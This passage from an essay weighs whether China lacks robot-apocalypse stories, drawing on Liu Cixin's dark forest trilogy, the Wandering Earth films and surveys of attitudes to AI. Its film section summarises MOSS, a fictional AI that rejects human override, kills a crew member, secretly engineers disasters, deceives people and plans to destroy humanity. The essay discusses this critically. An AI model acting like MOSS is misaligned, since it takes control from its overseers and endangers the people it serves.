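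A defender can reply that not every civilisation has to be a killer. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford described to Andrews a "nightmare scenario" in which one civilisation long ago decided to destroy every living world it found, which would make hiding sensible for all the others. But this scenario supports Brin's version of the universe, which has few killers, and not Liu's.

Liu's defenders might also appeal to natural selection, arguing that the civilisations that play the game best would survive longest. *Is the universe really a 'dark forest' full of hostile aliens* (2024), an essay from The Conversation, objects that Darwin had evidence for competition between living things, whereas nobody has evidence about competition between alien civilisations. It adds that real forests are noisy and full of species that depend on one another. The point about evidence is the better one, because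 flowers and birds came to depend on each other over countless generations of contact, and Liu's civilisations have no contact at all.

Andrews objects to the second axiom on the grounds that distant civilisations would each have nearly limitless planets, asteroids and stars to exploit. But steady growth would use up even these supplies quickly. A civilisation whose use of materials grew by 1 per cent a year would double it about every 70 years, and after 7,000 years would need roughly 10³⁰ times as much as at the start. Its growth would have to slow long before then, because it cannot reach new matter faster than light. The axiom is therefore safer as a claim about pressure on resources in the distant future than as a reason to attack now.

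Ou tests the chain of suspicion mathematically. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the other side will strike no matter what. Some peaceful civilisations may also strike out of fear, which makes everyone more afraid and leads still more of them to strike. If the share of peaceful civilisations that would strike always equals the current level of fear, fear climbs from 2 per cent to 4, then 6, and reaches about 87 after a hundred rounds, approaching certainty. But if all peaceful civilisations strike only when they think an attack is at least, say, 10 per cent likely, fear stays at 2 per cent. Whether endless suspicion produces endless fear therefore depends on how afraid a civilisation must be before it strikes, which neither axiom specifies.

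Civilisations may also be able to judge each other's intentions without communicating. Karim Jebari of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm argues that if the galaxy is full of civilisations that could destroy Earth, there must be a reason why none has. Perhaps a great power keeps the peace, or attacks across such distances are too hard. Aliens could reason the same way about their own survival, which would give each side grounds to expect restraint from the other.

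The idea of a technological explosion has some scientific support. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers travellers moving so close to the speed of light that a year in the galaxy passes in less than an hour on board. A rival could arise during what seemed to them a short trip. The paper concludes that this vulnerability gives such civilisations a strong motive to hide, or to send out probes that pre-emptively destroy possible enemies. Still, as Ou points out, counting every future power as a threat assumes that a civilisation will become willing to destroy another once it is able to.

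Smith's main objection is that Luo Ji's argument assumes, without saying so, that the forest is dark, when space is mostly transparent. Advanced civilisations could build huge telescopes, examine every star and destroy whatever they found without waiting for anyone to send a message. Earth survives until Ye replies, which suggests that nobody in the novels is looking very hard. Hiding would not be easy either. The astronomer Seth Shostak told Andrews that people have never considered switching off their radars to avoid being noticed by aliens.

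To explain the Fermi paradox, the dark forest must also apply to almost every civilisation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes this point about all such theories, since even if 99 per cent of civilisations disappeared, the remaining 1 per cent would still leave the paradox unexplained. The paper argues that we know so little about the origins of life and intelligence that it would not be surprising if humans were alone. The absence of any sign of aliens is therefore very weak evidence that the universe is as Liu describes it.

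### Hiding without shooting

The dark forest argument contains two pieces of advice, to hide and to strike, and the case for hiding is much stronger. Ou shows that hiding is the better choice if some hostile civilisations exist, broadcasting makes discovery more likely, and extinction is bad enough. Some scientists give similar advice. According to the Conversation essay, the protocol for first contact that Kelly Smith and John Traphagan proposed in 2020 begins "First, do nothing."

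Ou also shows that the two axioms alone do not lead civilisations to strike. Two civilisations could accept both and remain at peace if they could check each other's intentions, if someone enforced agreements between them, if defence were much easier than attack, or if they communicated quickly and often. This happens in the trilogy, where the two worlds live in an uneasy peace once the Trisolarans can observe Luo Ji closely enough to judge whether he means his threat.

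In Ou's model, a failed strike reveals the attacker to its target, which shoots back. This greatly changes the earlier illustration. Suppose again that extinction counts as a loss of 1,000, and that a strike counts as a loss of 1 and there is a 2 per cent chance that the other side attacks. With weapons that work 90 per cent of the time, waiting has an expected loss of 18 and attacking one of 91. With weapons that work 99 per cent of the time, the expected losses are about 20 for waiting and 11 for attacking. A first strike therefore looks sensible only if the weapons are nearly perfect.

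Other researchers have reached more warlike conclusions. Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis applied a two-player model of the Cold War to first contact in 2018, and found that attacking was the safer choice for players who could not communicate, though they thought it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first. In 2024 Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy found that a strong civilisation may attack a weaker one if it expects to be overtaken and does not know the other's intentions. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (2026), by the game theorists Navarro and Pereau, considers a planet that many civilisations have spotted. Each wants the planet destroyed but would rather another civilisation did the shooting. As the number of civilisations grows, the chance that at least one shoots approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of shooting and *v* the benefit of the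 planet's destruction. If the benefit is 20 times the cost, the chance approaches 95 per cent.

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) reviews sixteen models of preemptive strikes, including these. Ten assume that the players know about everyone else present. In a dark forest nobody can know that, and an unseen third party might punish a player for attacking or help one that holds back. Dam proves that any argument for striking first that ignores unseen parties fails if there is an even chance that one of them will act, unless every alternative to striking is certain to be fatal.

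This holds even against a known aggressor. In one of Dam's examples, a civilisation that strikes such a neighbour survives an expected 2.63 of three periods, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is guaranteed to be better only if the chance that an unseen party will act is at most about 45 per cent. When the civilisation plans two hundred periods ahead, that limit falls to about 4 per cent.

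Janne Korhonen had made a similar argument less formally in 2013. An attacker has to get four things right, including hitting its target and avoiding retaliation from anyone it has failed to detect. Even if it is 95 per cent sure of each, it has a nearly 19 per cent chance of being punished. With *r* at 0.19 in the first illustration, a strike would bring an expected loss of 191 to prevent one of 20. Nobody knows the real values of *p* and *r*, so none of this proves that aliens would be peaceful. But the strike that Luo Ji treats as a matter of logic is a bet that nobody dangerous is watching.

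### Alien invaders and rebellious machines

A dark forest attack is not a machine revolt, because humans did not make the attackers. This also changes how the story feels. Shelley's creature has a grievance against the man who abandoned it, and Čapek's robots kill the people who put them to work. But the civilisation that destroys the solar system in *Death's End* has no history with humanity, so nobody in the story can conclude that people should not have built it.

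The two kinds of story nonetheless have a similar structure. A deceptive machine can make the same reassuring statements as a loyal one, just as a hostile civilisation can send a friendly message. Many people who fear AI also expect something like the technological explosion, in which a system that is harmless today becomes far more powerful before anyone can react. Skynet attacks first, by the same reasoning as Liu's hunters.

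However, the makers of a machine have advantages that Luo Ji lacks. They can inspect it, test it, talk to it every day and decide whether to switch it on, so the conditions that Ou says could keep the peace between civilisations are easier to meet with machines, at least while the machines are weaker than their makers. Readers can use the trilogy's vocabulary to describe AI as either manageable or dangerous, but the trilogy doesn't favour either view. A reader could accept everything in *The Dark Forest* and still think that AI is manageable, while another could decide that building a more intelligent being amounts to bringing one of Liu's hunters to Earth.

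Liu himself has compared AI to aliens. *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization*, a Global Times report (Chen, 2026), says he called AI a philosophical other, like the aliens in the universe. He said that if AI comes to far exceed human intelligence while people stay as they are, AI becomes the alien and survival becomes the first question. This applies the first axiom of his dark forest argument to something people have made.

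### The trilogy's own machines

The most important machines in the novels are the sophons. Domus' *In 3 Body Problem, humans' secret weapon is fiction* (2024) describes them as proton-sized supercomputers that the Trisolarans use for surveillance and communication. 凤凰网's *刘慈欣谈AI* (2026) ("Liu Cixin on AI") explains that the Trisolarans make a sophon by unfolding a proton into two dimensions, etching circuits on it and folding it up again. The sophons cripple human science without having to kill scientists, because they interfere with particle accelerators on Earth so that physicists can no longer trust their results.

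Critics disagree about whether the sophons are AI. Smith calls them sentient, while the 凤凰网 article says they are not AI in today's sense. The disagreement matters little to the claim that China has no robot-apocalypse stories, because the sophons do what the Trisolarans want. So does the droplet, the smooth, almost indestructible probe that destroys Earth's fleet.

In *Death's End* the Trisolarans also have an android on Earth, which the sophons control. It looks like a woman and is called Sophon. When Cheng Xin fails to send the broadcast, the android orders the people of Earth to resettle, mostly in Australia, and oversees the operation. It is a governor carrying out its makers' policy, but someone who read the scene out of context could easily mistake it for a robot apocalypse, because a humanoid machine is giving orders to a defeated humanity.

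The "Killer" virus in *The Dark Forest* comes closest to the plot of a Western film about murderous machines. After Luo Ji wakes from a long hibernation in an automated city, ordinary devices begin to attack him in what at first look like accidents. The cause is a computer virus that directs any automated system within reach to kill him. Unlike the sophons, the virus was made by humans, but they belonged to a movement that sided with the Trisolarans, and they chose Luo Ji as the victim. The virus is still carrying out their order long after its release.

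None of these machines forms a purpose of its own or rebels against the Trisolarans, so the trilogy contains machines used as weapons but no machine revolt. Liu had evidently thought of such a revolt before, since he had already written *China 2185*. In the trilogy he imagined a civilisation that has intelligent machines far beyond anything on Earth and no trouble controlling them.

### Liu on artificial intelligence

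Liu's public statements about AI over the past decade range from alarm to affection. In December 2016, he wrote in *The Robot Revolution Will Be the Quietest One* (Liu, 2016) that a science fiction writer had a duty to warn humanity that the robot revolution had begun. He was responding to the spread of self-driving cars, which people had not thought of as robots. Two years later he wrote his admiring review of *Gate of the Machines*.

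Liu took a warmer view in October 2026, when he told a People's Daily reporter, "I have a strong affection for AI" (People's Daily Online, *A conversation with Liu Cixin*, 2026). He called his attitude unconventional, since most people worry about whether AI will replace or conquer humanity. He argued that humans evolved to survive in the wilderness and will never spread into the wider universe with the bodies and minds they have, but that AI could overcome those limits. He said AI points to the future of Earth's civilisation, and that this future "may not belong to humans, but it will still be meaningful".

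Liu does not think people are certain to lose control of AI. He told People's Daily that the usual picture of a sudden leap in machine intelligence may be too simple, and that humanity "still has many cards to play". He expects brain-computer interfaces to develop alongside AI, so that people and machines gradually merge, which is how Jiang's and Wang Jinkang's characters survive. He is less relaxed about his own profession. He asked what role authors would have if in ten years AI could write a better manuscript in five minutes than a person could in five months. He uses AI mainly as a search tool and has never written fiction with it, though according to 凤凰网 he said he would now give AI more space in his stories.

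Liu's affection for AI is hard to reconcile with his advice about aliens. In a postscript to the American edition of *The Three-Body Problem*, quoted in Discover, he urged readers to be kind to one another but to assume "the worst of intentions" in anyone beyond the solar system. If AI could become the alien, it is not obvious why it deserves affection. He may regard AI as Earth's heir. The first axiom concerns the survival of a civilisation, and a civilisation of machines descended from human work could satisfy it even if no humans were left. Liu has not put it this way, but it would explain why losing the future to AI seems meaningful to him and losing it to the Trisolarans does not. He would then take comfort in AI having a human maker, which in *Frankenstein* is what makes the creature's revolt a betrayal.

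These remarks count against the idea that Chinese calm about AI comes from never having imagined it as a threat. Liu knows the frightening stories and is fond of AI anyway, because he values the continuation of intelligence and exploration more than human control of them. But he is only one man, and an unusual one, and he was speaking to the Communist Party's main newspaper. Chen's newspaper had reported in September 2025 that Liu thinks Chinese science fiction often envisions brighter futures than foreign science fiction does, so he partly agrees with the commentators whom his best-known books seem to contradict.

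### Extinction as a familiar story

The trilogy shows that Chinese readers do have images of human extinction. They see Earth's fleet destroyed, humanity herded into captivity and the solar system flattened. The New Yorker's *Liu Cixin’s War of the Worlds*, a 2019 profile, put sales at some eight million copies worldwide. Lifeboat Foundation's *Liu Cixin’s War of the Worlds*, an extract from the same profile, adds that the books' success has been credited with turning science fiction from a marginal taste in China into a mainstream one. This is roughly what Fei Dao had hoped for in 2013.

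Even if each of the eight million copies had gone to a different reader in China, they would have reached fewer than one in a hundred of the country's 1.4 billion people. But the story has spread well beyond the books, through television and online argument, and executives and strategists borrow its terms. The *Wandering Earth* films brought another of Liu's stories about an Earth in danger to cinemas. Zhang found a popular discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu about why humanity chose Cheng Xin as Swordholder. An answer from the Communist Youth League's official account had received more than 80,000 votes.

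The most popular answers in that discussion, including the League's, compare Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States. The readers who voted for them saw a foreign power with better technology as a threat to their existence. That fits Selina Xu's emphasis on memories of military defeat much better than it fits a fear of machines.

The plot of *Death's End* encourages this reading. People die because they left a technology alone, whereas in *Frankenstein* a man brings disaster on himself by making something he should have left alone. Before the solar system's destruction, the authorities outlaw research into ships that travel at the speed of light, partly out of fear that the very rich would use them to escape. Thomas Wade, a ruthless official, continues the work in secret and comes close to war with the United Nations. Cheng Xin makes him surrender, and he is executed. When the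 attack comes, a ship developed from his programme is the only means of escape.

Zhang connects this with the "industrial party", a loose online group of Chinese techno-nationalists who believe that advanced countries always endanger technologically backward ones and who despise moral scruples as sentimental. Many of them hate Cheng Xin. An essay on the website Sohu blamed her for ending civilisation "in the name of love and equality". Zhang does not think the trilogy endorses dictatorship, but she criticises Liu for building the story on a choice between humane values and survival. Liu has contributed to this reading by describing Cheng Xin as someone who cares only about her own conscience.

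Other Chinese critics object to the books' social Darwinism and their treatment of women, so the industrial party does not speak for all readers. Votes on Zhihu don't show what most people thought of the story either. Liu seems uneasy about its reception. He told People's Daily that he included the darker themes to keep readers engaged, might hesitate over some of them now, and sometimes feels he has "lit a fire that now burns beyond my control". The full title of his 2014 essay on the trilogy, *The Worst of All Possible Universes*, also mentions "the Best of All Possible Earths".

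The trilogy's reception bears on the causal version of the absence claim because it suggests that what a story blames for a catastrophe may matter more than how frightening the catastrophe is. Americans who have watched *The Terminator* and Chinese readers who have finished *Death's End* have all imagined the end of the world. But in *The Terminator* people build the AI that kills them, while in *Death's End* they ban a technology that could have saved them. A Chinese reader may well finish the book wanting faster research.

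## What Chinese cinema audiences have seen

The two films based on Liu Cixin's short story "The Wandering Earth" have sold many times more tickets in China than his Three-Body trilogy has sold copies worldwide. Frant Gwo (Guo Fan in Mandarin) directed both films, which follow a project to push the Earth to another star before the Sun destroys it. They feature a computer, MOSS, that is prepared to let everyone on Earth die. The films' popularity is evidence against the claim that machine-revolt stories are little known in China.

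### A computer that gives up on the Earth

In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), a world government has built 10,000 giant engines to move the planet, and half of humanity lives underground. The Earth is swinging past Jupiter to gain speed when a surge in Jupiter's gravity sets off earthquakes that disable many of the engines, and the Earth begins to fall towards Jupiter.

MOSS runs the space station that accompanies the Earth. An astronaut, Liu Peiqiang, discovers that MOSS has decided to abandon the planet and use the station as an ark to carry Earth's plants and animals to a new world. MOSS reasons that if the Earth is lost anyway, the station is all that remains of civilisation, and nobody should risk it on a rescue that will probably fail.

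MOSS puts the crew into hibernation, but Liu breaks out. MOSS wakes a Russian cosmonaut to stop him, but the cosmonaut takes Liu's side. The station's automatic defences kill the cosmonaut during a spacewalk. Liu reaches the control room, where the system rejects his attempts to cancel the evacuation. On Earth, his son has thought of igniting the mixture of gases between the two planets so that the explosion pushes the Earth clear. Liu starts a fire that disables MOSS, then flies the station into the flame of an Earth engine to set off the blast, which kills him and saves the Earth.

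Simon Abrams, in *The Wandering Earth movie review (2019)*, calls MOSS a "HAL-9000-style" program. HAL 9000 is the shipboard computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which kills most of its crew before the last astronaut disconnects it. *The Wandering Earth* clearly borrows the hibernating crew, the death outside the ship and the lone astronaut who has to disable the machine. Unlike HAL, which kills to protect a mission, MOSS would sacrifice a whole planet to protect what it considers civilisation.

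It isn't obvious that MOSS rebels in this film. According to *The Wandering Earth (2019, Director Frant Gwo)*, an online essay, MOSS's makers programmed it to put preserving the station above everything else, including the Earth. If so, MOSS is following its instructions, more like the sorcerer's apprentice's broom than Skynet. The evacuation procedures that Liu tries to cancel also suggest that somebody planned for this. On its own, the first film is a borderline case, much like *Colossus*.

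### What the prequel reveals

*The Wandering Earth II* (2023) is a prequel that begins in 2044. Supporters of the Digital Life Project want to save humanity by copying minds into computers. The world government shuts the project down, and the project's supporters destroy an elevator that carries supplies into space.

Tu Hengyu, a Chinese computer engineer, has a two-minute recording of the mind of his dead daughter, Yaya. He wants to give her a complete life, so he uploads her into 550W, the most advanced quantum computer available. The engines on the Moon explode, and the Moon starts falling towards the Earth. The government decides to blow up the Moon with the world's nuclear weapons, and 300 elderly astronauts volunteer to stay and set them off by hand. Tu uploads a copy of himself before he drowns in a flooded data centre in Beijing. His copy and Yaya's restart a server just in time for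 the Earth's engines to fire.

In a scene during the credits, 550W, which now calls itself MOSS, tells Tu's digital copy that it had a part in every major crisis, including some that have not happened yet. These presumably include the near-collision with Jupiter in the first film. MOSS has become conscious by studying Yaya and has concluded that humanity is a threat. It intends to wipe people out, though it may preserve them as digital copies under its rule. An earlier flash-forward shows an elderly Chinese diplomat taking part in an uprising against MOSS.

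This meets the definition of a machine-revolt story. MOSS has a purpose that none of its makers gave it, and it has been secretly acting on it for years. Because all of humanity is at stake, the film also counts as a robot apocalypse, even if the extermination is only a plan when the credits end.

### Villain, guardian or examiner

Critics disagree about what MOSS is. Petrus Liu, Waisbich and colleagues (2020) describe it as "a rogue artificial intelligence system with its own secret agenda" in *The Wandering Earth*, a collection of essays on the first film. An undated article, *In “The Wandering Earth” Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?*, goes further, with a subtitle about the need for early warning of rebellion in intelligent command systems. Abrams, however, praises the first film for not scapegoating anyone, including MOSS.

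The prequel gave critics more reason to see MOSS as a guardian. *The Ignition of Species Being*, a Marxist essay in the film journal Bright Lights, presents MOSS as a benefactor that has learned to stop people fighting one another by manufacturing disasters that force them to cooperate. The essay raises the possibility that MOSS also invented the dying Sun, citing a scene in which a trainee asks whether the solar crisis is real and his instructor replies, "There must be one. Otherwise, what's all this fighting for?"

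MOSS could also be testing humans. UNSW's *What the sci-fi blockbuster Wandering Earth II can teach us* (2023), by the doctoral students Yimin Xu and Guangyi Pan, says that MOSS brings the Earth close to destruction to see whether humans are willing to unite. The film partly supports this. When Liu Peiqiang applies for a post on the space station, 550W interviews him and deliberately provokes him as part of a stress test designed individually for each candidate.

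Yimin Xu and Pan object to how easily MOSS is forgiven in the film. They write that the survivors praise its intelligence once they learn its true purpose, and they compare this with a Chinese politics in which policies are judged by their results and the people who suffered for them are forgotten. But MOSS explains itself to Tu's digital copy, not to the survivors, and the glimpse of a future uprising suggests that people will not forgive it.

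MOSS's announcement that it means to wipe out humanity contradicts the view of it as a guardian or an examiner, unless a digital copy of a person counts as a survivor. The film's characters fight over whether it does. Supporters of the Digital Life Project would describe what MOSS offers as eternal life, while the world government would call it death. Liu Cixin, who produced both films and thinks a future that belongs to AI could still be meaningful, might find it harder than most viewers do to choose between these views.

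The disagreement over whether MOSS means well matters less than it seems to for the claim that China has no robot-apocalypse stories. Even on the most favorable reading, the prequel depicts a loss of control, because MOSS deceives people, causes disasters and answers to nobody.

### How many people have seen MOSS

The first *Wandering Earth* film took 4.687 billion yuan (about $694 million) and the second took 4.043 billion, according to the Global Times report *‘Wandering Earth 3’ script keeps being revised amid China’s rapid tech progress* (Jiang, 2026). Petrus Liu noted that by 2020 the first was the third-highest-grossing film ever in China; it has since slipped to about sixth. The second was the ninth-highest-grossing film in the world in 2023.

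If the average ticket cost 45 yuan, these takings amount to about 104 million tickets for the first film and about 90 million for the second. The true price may have been different, but even at 60 yuan the first film would have sold 78 million tickets, nearly ten times the worldwide sales of the Three-Body trilogy. None of the Chinese robot stories since 1949 is likely to have reached so many people so quickly.

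About 99 per cent of the first film's cinema takings came from China. It made less than $6 million in North America, although Netflix later streamed it abroad. Many people who write in English that China has no robot-apocalypse stories may not have seen the biggest one.

Selina Xu puts the recent films based on Liu's fiction on the optimistic Chinese side of her contrast, and most of what happens in them fits. But she puts two *Mission: Impossible* films on the American side because they feature a rogue AI. The *Wandering Earth* films also feature one, so by that rule they belong on the American side too. If they still count as optimistic, then perhaps a Hollywood film in which people defeat a rogue AI through courage and teamwork should as well.

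### Hollywood's machines in China

MOSS is partly a product of Hollywood. Gwo, the most successful science fiction director in China, has traced his wish to work in the genre to James Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the sequel to the film that introduced Skynet. He is only one viewer, but his example shows that the American robot-apocalypse story had reached China long before he put a murderous computer into a Chinese film.

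Ordinary Chinese writing about film also treats the same titles as familiar. 每日新闻摘录's *从科幻电影看人工智能的未来* (2026) ("The Future of AI as Seen in Science Fiction Films"), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, names the *Matrix* and *Terminator* series as the most influential science fiction films about AI. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have conquered humanity and keep people in a simulated world. The article gives the earnings of both series but summarises the plot only of *Atlas* (2024), a newer and less famous film in which a robot tries to end human civilisation. It also lists AI betraying humanity as one of the genre's standard plots, alongside AI helping people through a crisis or exploring space with them.

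It gives earnings of about $2.07 billion for six *Terminator* films and $1.79 billion for four *Matrix* films. These are worldwide totals with no separate figure for China, so they do not show how widely the films were seen there.

Hollywood science fiction easily drew large audiences in China in 2019. *Bumblebee*, about an alien robot, led the box office for the first three weekends of the year. In late February, *Alita: Battle Angel*, about a girl with a mechanical body, took first place from *The Wandering Earth* with a weekend of $64 million. In April, *Avengers: Endgame* had a weekend of $176 million, close to the $180 million *The Wandering Earth* made in its best weekend. But Bumblebee is friendly and Alita is a heroine, so Chinese viewers could have seen both of their films without seeing a robot turn on its makers.

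*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of AI ethics in China and the European Union, gives a historical reason to expect that Chinese people have had less exposure to such stories. It adds the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem to the dark writers whom the Sino-Soviet split kept from Chinese readers. It also describes a common story in Western science fiction in which AI becomes conscious and then invariably tries to overpower humans. "Invariably" is too strong, as Asimov's robots and the operating system in *Her* show. The argument about isolation fits readers of the 1960s and 1970s much better than the 2023 audiences who watched MOSS become conscious and plan to overpower humans. If early isolation still matters, older Chinese people should know fewer of these stories than younger people do.

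*Frankenstein* has changed meaning in Chinese since Liang Qichao used the monster as an image of national strength. In September 2026 the business site Huxiu published *AI会杀死我们吗* ("Will AI Kill Us?"), an essay that uses Shelley's novel to explain why many people who build AI are afraid of it. It borrows the French sociologist Bruno Latour's argument that Frankenstein's real crime was abandoning his creature, and applies it to researchers who issue warnings as they resign from AI companies.

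The essay uses the vocabulary of machine revolt, including *shikong* ("out of control"), but the frightened people in it are mostly Western engineers and executives. It says that ordinary people do not seem to feel much yet. A Chinese reader could finish it knowing all about the fear and still think of it as something that happens in Silicon Valley.

### Does it matter where a story comes from?

A defender of the absence claim can object that none of these imported films belongs to a Chinese tradition. The objection matters for the existence and rarity versions of the claim, but not for the causal version, because a story can frighten people wherever it was written.

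Commentators also apply the idea of a native tradition unevenly. *Frankenstein* is an English novel and *R.U.R.* is a Czech play, but commentators don't assume that foreign origins make them less frightening to Americans.

Origin could still matter, because viewers may discount a danger that a story places in another country. A Chinese audience might take *The Terminator* as a warning about the American military. Chinese authors around 1980 often set their own dark stories about technology in other countries, so the habit of placing such dangers abroad has some history. Chinese viewers might therefore be familiar with imported robot-apocalypse stories without being frightened by them.

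MOSS is a useful test of this idea because its story connects the danger to China. A Chinese engineer uploads the child whose mind makes the computer conscious, and part of the disaster happens in Beijing. But MOSS works for a world government headquartered in New York, so a viewer who wanted to blame foreigners could.

### What a ticket can show

Box-office figures show only how many people paid to see a film, which is not enough to assess the familiarity version of the claim. At the same ticket price of 45 yuan, the first *Wandering Earth* film reached at most about 7 per cent of China's population in cinemas. The two films together reached at most about 14 per cent, assuming nobody bought more than one ticket. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in the United States in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films such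 as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

The two figures are not really comparable. The American one covers several films, seen in any form over decades, while the Chinese one leaves out television and streaming. But the 4.687 billion yuan doesn't show that Chinese people know machine-revolt stories as well as Americans do. A Chinese survey that asked the same question as CBS would be much better evidence.

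Ticket sales also don't show why people went or what they believed afterwards. Both *Wandering Earth* films opened on Chinese New Year's Day, when many families go to the cinema together. Zeng Lu, a contributor to the collection by Petrus Liu and colleagues, attributes the first film's success to public eagerness for China to play a greater part in the world. People's Daily praised the film for showing humankind changing its destiny together instead of superheroes saving the world. Most of the collection's essays focus on geopolitics, gender and family. Jenco (2024), a political theorist at the London School of Economics, describes the prequel as a film in which virtuous leaders guide humanity.

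These critics have good reason to give MOSS little space. It is an obstacle in a film about moving a planet, and it does not announce its plan to destroy humanity until the credits. The film is almost three hours long, and some of the audience had probably started to leave by then.

The films also give mixed lessons about technology. In the first, Liu Peiqiang is right to reject a machine's calculation that the Earth is lost, and Waisbich reads this as a reminder that free will separates people from machines. But giant engines keep the Earth alive throughout. In the prequel, the upload that wakes MOSS also creates the digital daughter who helps to save everyone. A viewer might learn to distrust a computer's judgement and still want more engines, more computers and perhaps a digital copy of a dead relative. If so, public enthusiasm for AI could be much the same even after a hundred million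 ticket sales, which would count against the idea that people are calm only because they have never seen such a story.

The third film could give MOSS a bigger part. Wang Hongwei, who advises on its script, said in June 2026 that the filmmakers were following AI closely and updating the film's depiction of AI's future, according to 中国电影报道's *流浪地球3全程跟进AI技术发展* (2026) ("The Wandering Earth 3 Keeps Pace with AI"). In August, Gwo said he was still revising the script because Chinese technology was advancing too quickly.

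The film is due in two parts, the first on 6 February 2027, again on Lunar New Year's Day, and the second in 2028. By 6 December 2026, more than 400,000 people had used a ticketing app to mark the first part as one they wanted to see, according to 都市现场's *《流浪地球3》想看人数突破40万* (2026) ("More Than 400,000 Want to See The Wandering Earth 3"). The official synopsis describes a dying Sun, a dangerous voyage and a younger generation that has to step forward, but does not mention MOSS.

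## Surveys and experiments on whether stories shape fear of AI

Commentators who contrast a hopeful China with a fearful America often cite figures showing that 84 per cent of people in China are excited about AI, compared with 38 per cent in the United States. Selina Xu uses these figures in her openDemocracy essay and attributes them to a recent Stanford University study. The lack of robot-apocalypse stories is meant to explain this 46-point gap, so the exact question people answered matters.

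### The survey behind the figures

These figures appear in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, but the polling company Ipsos collected them. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. According to a footnote, the Chinese data may not appear in Ipsos's own published reports, which makes them harder to check.

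Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence" made them excited and, in a separate item, whether they made them nervous. This wording calls to mind a chatbot or a translation app. Someone can be excited about such tools and still expect a much more powerful system to escape human control one day.

Respondents could also say they were both excited and nervous. Stanford HAI reports that fewer than half of Chinese respondents were nervous. If the figure were 40 per cent, for example, at least 24 per cent would have been both, because 84 per cent were excited and the two figures add up to 124. Commentators who treat excitement as the opposite of fear overlook these people.

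Chance cannot explain the gap between the two countries, because Ipsos questioned an average of about 770 people per country, which gives a margin of error of roughly three points. A bigger worry is that online surveys tend to miss people in the countryside, where about 451 million Chinese people live, nearly a third of the population. But even if Ipsos reached only city-dwellers and no rural person was excited about AI, about 57 per cent of the whole country would still be excited.

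Online surveys may also attract unusually keen users of technology. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online. More than 80 per cent of employees in China, India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Yet Stanford HAI points out that figures for whole populations show AI spreading further in richer countries. One likely reason for the mismatch is that online surveys in poorer countries mostly reach people who already use AI. If this also happened in Ipsos's survey, 84 per cent is too high for China as a whole. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes, and nobody can tell from the answers how many.

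Newer data support the American half of the contrast. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on the company's 2026 survey, reports that Americans were more likely than people in any other country surveyed to expect AI to make their economy worse. Among Americans, 10 per cent thought AI was having a positive effect on society, 35 per cent thought the effect was negative, and most of the rest called it mixed. People elsewhere also expect a lot to change, with 66 per cent across all the countries surveyed expecting AI products to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years (Ipsos, 2026).

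### Asking about extinction

The claim that China has no robot-apocalypse stories is about fear of catastrophe, so asking people about catastrophe would test it better than asking about AI products. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. That July, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters polled by YouGov agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When a student association put it to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40 per cent agreed.

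The two groups answered a year apart, and Harvard students are not typical Americans. But the students grew up in a country full of stories about murderous machines, and were still much less likely to agree than voters in general. Agreement doesn't necessarily mean fear, since people can want governments to prepare for a disaster they think very unlikely.

Psychologists have asked people in China about extinction more directly. A five-item questionnaire, available in German, Chinese and English, measures acceptance of AI with one statement about trust and another about benefits. It measures fear with three more: that the respondent fears AI, that AI will destroy humankind, and that it will cause many job losses. Samples made up mostly of students produced these average scores out of 10:

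| | Acceptance | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6.88 | 4.24 |
| Germany | 4.81 | 4.64 |

In one questionnaire study, Chinese students accepted AI much more than German students did, but feared it only slightly less. A later study with the same questionnaire again found greater acceptance in China but did not confirm a difference in fear, as Brauner, Glawe and colleagues note in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024).

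These results suggest that Chinese optimism is mostly about benefits. They do not show what either group thought about extinction alone, because the fear score combines it with unemployment. The psychologists also could not confirm that people in different countries use the scale the same way, so a gap of 0.4 points means very little.

### Seventy-one possible futures

Brauner and colleagues compared views in Germany and China using 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Some were mundane, such as AI teaching students or approving loans. Others came from science fiction, including AI destroying humanity, escaping human control and seeing humans as a threat. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they felt positive or negative about it overall. The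 researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks and asked people to pass the survey on. A Chinese graduate student sent it to friends, colleagues and relatives. After they removed incomplete responses and people from other countries, 60 participants from China and 52 from Germany remained. Most were young and well educated, and about 70 per cent of the Chinese participants were women. The survey asked where people came from, so some of the Chinese participants may have been living in Germany.

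On average, the two groups rated the statements as follows:

| | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 11.9 | 22.2 |
| Personal risk | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| Benefit | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Overall feeling | 19.7 | −11.9 |

The Chinese participants saw less risk and more benefit than the German participants and felt much more positive overall, though the difference in likelihood was not statistically significant. Yet the two groups scored almost the same on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI. The averages on its positive half were 4.34 for China and 4.32 for Germany, and the difference on its negative half was not statistically significant. The contrast therefore depends partly on whether people are asked about AI in general or about particular futures.

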